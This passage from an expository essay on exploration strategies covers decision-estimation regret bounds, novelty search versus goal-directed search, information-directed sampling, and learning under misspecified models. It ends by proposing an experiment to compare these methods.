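The learner chooses a distribution $p$ over decisions $\pi$, and an adversary then chooses the true model $M$. The first two terms give the regret, which is the expected reward of the best decision under $M$ minus that of the learner's decision. The last term is a scale $\gamma$ times the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how differently $M$ and $\bar{M}$ predict the outcome. If the coefficient is small, the learner can choose decisions that either lose little reward or provide evidence that its estimate $\bar{M}$ is wrong. Models that differ only in the colour of an irrelevant card call for the same decisions, so the learner doesn't need to tell them apart.

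The coefficient gives a lower limit on any algorithm's regret. The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm comes close to this limit if the learner can estimate the model efficiently. For $A$ unrelated slot machines, the coefficient is roughly $A/\gamma$. The lower limit then grows as $\sqrt{AT}$, and the algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt{AT\log|\mathcal{M}|}$ for a finite class of models $\mathcal{M}$. With a million models, the algorithm's regret is about 3.7 times the lower limit, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) describes this kind of gap as largely unsolved.

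The lower limit can also show that a search is hopeless without more structure. In reinforcement learning where the value of the best behaviour is a linear function of $d$ features, regret can grow as $2^d$, which is about a million for 20 features. If the environment is deterministic, regret grows only as $d$.

These results assume that the true model belongs to $\mathcal{M}$. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) consider the theory essentially complete for problems with one decision per round. For problems with several decisions per round, they show that this assumption is not enough for efficient learning, and say it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice.

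### Stepping stones

Critics of fixed goals object that nobody knows in advance which results will lead to a major discovery. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The intermediate steps, which they call stepping stones, may look nothing like the goal.

Their main evidence is the robot maze. Novelty search solved the harder version in 39 of 40 runs, while a goal-directed search, which rewarded closeness to the exit, solved it in only 3. Both methods always solved an easier maze, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and the goal-directed search needed 56,334. The goal-directed search also produced networks with almost three times as many connections as those from novelty search. Selecting robots at random solved the easier maze in only 21 of 40 runs, so novelty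 search was doing more than searching at random.

This is strong evidence against rewarding closeness to a goal, but weaker evidence against having a goal. A searcher seeking information about the route would value a corridor that led away from the exit, if their model allowed for such routes. Novelty search also depended indirectly on the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped because the task was to reach a place. Without the maze's outer walls, novelty search usually failed, as did goal-directed search, which succeeded in 2 of 100 runs.

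A search that values information about the goal can credit some stepping stones even when they bring no immediate improvement. Russo and Van Roy consider a machine that pays a reward of 1 half the time and an unfamiliar one that pays the same reward either 75% or 25% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that the unfamiliar machine has the higher rate, its expected payout is 0.35. One win raises this to 0.46, which is still below 0.5, but a second win raises it to 0.60. The knowledge gradient method counts only improvements that a single result could bring, so it never tries the unfamiliar machine. Information-directed sampling sometimes does, because even the first result changes the probability that the unfamiliar machine is better.

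But some stepping stones give no information about the goal on their own. Suppose that two of 1,000 envelopes each contain a red or black card, and that the prize is behind the left door if the colours match and the right door if they don't. Either card alone leaves the odds at 50%, so each envelope scores 0 bits, the same as a coin toss, although the pair is worth 1 bit. Scoring pairs would solve this problem, but 1,000 envelopes form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A searcher who simply wanted to learn what was in the envelopes would find both cards after opening 667 on average, so here curiosity about apparent trivia beats a goal-directed search that looks only one step ahead.

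### Many goals at once

One reply is to broaden the goal instead of abandoning it. Armengol Urpí and colleagues have a robot explore where its value estimates disagree. In effect, their goal covers every reward function that someone might later choose. They note that a bonus unrelated to any reward can make a robot explore irrelevant aspects of its environment.

A broad goal can give stepping stones value. In the example with matching cards, suppose 80% of later questions concern the prize and 10% concern the colour of each card. The first card is now worth 0.1 bits and the coin is still worth nothing, so the searcher opens an envelope. The second card is then worth 0.9 bits, because it reveals both its own colour and the location of the prize.

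It is hard to decide how broad a range of goals to prepare for. If later questions are equally likely to concern any of 1,000 cards, every card is equally valuable at first, so the searcher is back to opening envelopes at random. Similarly, preparing for every possible reward function includes preparing for one that rewards the robot for memorising number plates. In practice, Armengol Urpí and colleagues represent each task by a short list of numbers, so the robot can prepare only for differences between tasks that the list captures. The choice of representation therefore limits the goal, much as the choice of behaviour did in novelty search.

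The goal should also be narrower when fewer trials are possible. A chemist who can run only 50 tests would do better to use most of them on a narrow set of questions and a few to look for results that might matter later.

### When every model is wrong

Any relevance score comes from a model, and in unfamiliar regions the true process may differ from every model the searcher considers. In that case, the regret bounds for information-directed sampling and Estimation-to-Decisions no longer apply. EPIG has no regret bound, but its estimate of which label would help most may be wrong.

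Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyses Thompson sampling in this situation. When the learner has a finite set of models, all of them wrong, its beliefs quickly concentrate on a subset that fits comparatively well, but its total regret can keep growing in proportion to time. In simulations of up to 20,000 rounds, the learner assumed that the reward curve was a parabola, but the true curve consisted of two straight pieces or had a narrow dip. The average regret per round levelled off above zero. Dai considers the loss in these simulations fairly modest, but even a loss of 0.05 per round adds up to 1,000 over 20,000 rounds.

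Choosing the data can make a wrong model worse. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, compare the learned predictor $\hat{f}$ with the truth $f^*$ and with $\bar{f}$, the best predictor in the model class:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat{f}-f^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\bar{f}-f^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\hat{f}-\bar{f})^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}(\bar{f}-f^*)(\hat{f}-\bar{f}).$$

If the best predictor is 1 too low at some point and the learned predictor is another 0.5 lower, the learned predictor's squared error is $1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25$. If it is 0.5 higher than the best predictor, its squared error is $1 + 0.25 - 1 = 0.25$. Whether it is higher or lower depends partly on where the learner collected its data.

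They also prove an upper bound on the error, one term of which does not shrink with more data. This term is the square of the best predictor's largest error, multiplied by the largest ratio of how often an input occurs in later use to how often it occurs in training. If the best predictor is never wrong by more than 0.1, but the search sampled some region a fiftieth as often as later users need it, this term is $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. If the search never samples a region, the ratio there is infinite. In their experiments, a score that also favoured representative data and errors that cancel did better than information gain alone.

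Another approach is to plan for the worst case. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) choose the experiment that gives the most information even if an adversary changes the true process. They show that if the adversary can change the process without limit, it can make the results unrelated to the question, so no experiment has guaranteed value. The user must therefore state in advance how far the truth may lie from the model. The learner then gives each result less weight. At one setting, evidence that would normally favour one hypothesis over another by 9 to 1 counts as only 3 to 1.

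*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives a guarantee for choosing which examples to label. The user does not need to know the model's error, but the guarantee holds only if that error is no larger than the accuracy the user wants. The work cites an older algorithm that avoids this condition but is computationally inefficient.

A theorem could change this picture if it showed that the regret of a goal-directed search is at most its usual bound plus a penalty proportional to the model's error, and that the search can estimate that error from its own trials. Dai cites earlier work on regret in some slot-machine problems with wrong models, but a general result would also have to cover long sequences of decisions. Even then, it could not guarantee the model's accuracy in places nobody has tried, because two worlds can give the same results in every trial so far and still differ there.

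An experiment could test how much the missing guarantee matters. Researchers would build a simulated world that none of the search's models matches exactly, with many learnable but useless facts, a few useful ones, and some that are useful only in combination. They would give every search method the same number of trials, then test each one on tasks announced before the search and on tasks drawn after it. If searching for information about the target did best on the announced tasks, it would be a reasonable choice even without a theorem. If novelty search or learning progress did better on the later tasks, that would support the stepping-stone argument, at least for searchers who don't yet know what they will need.
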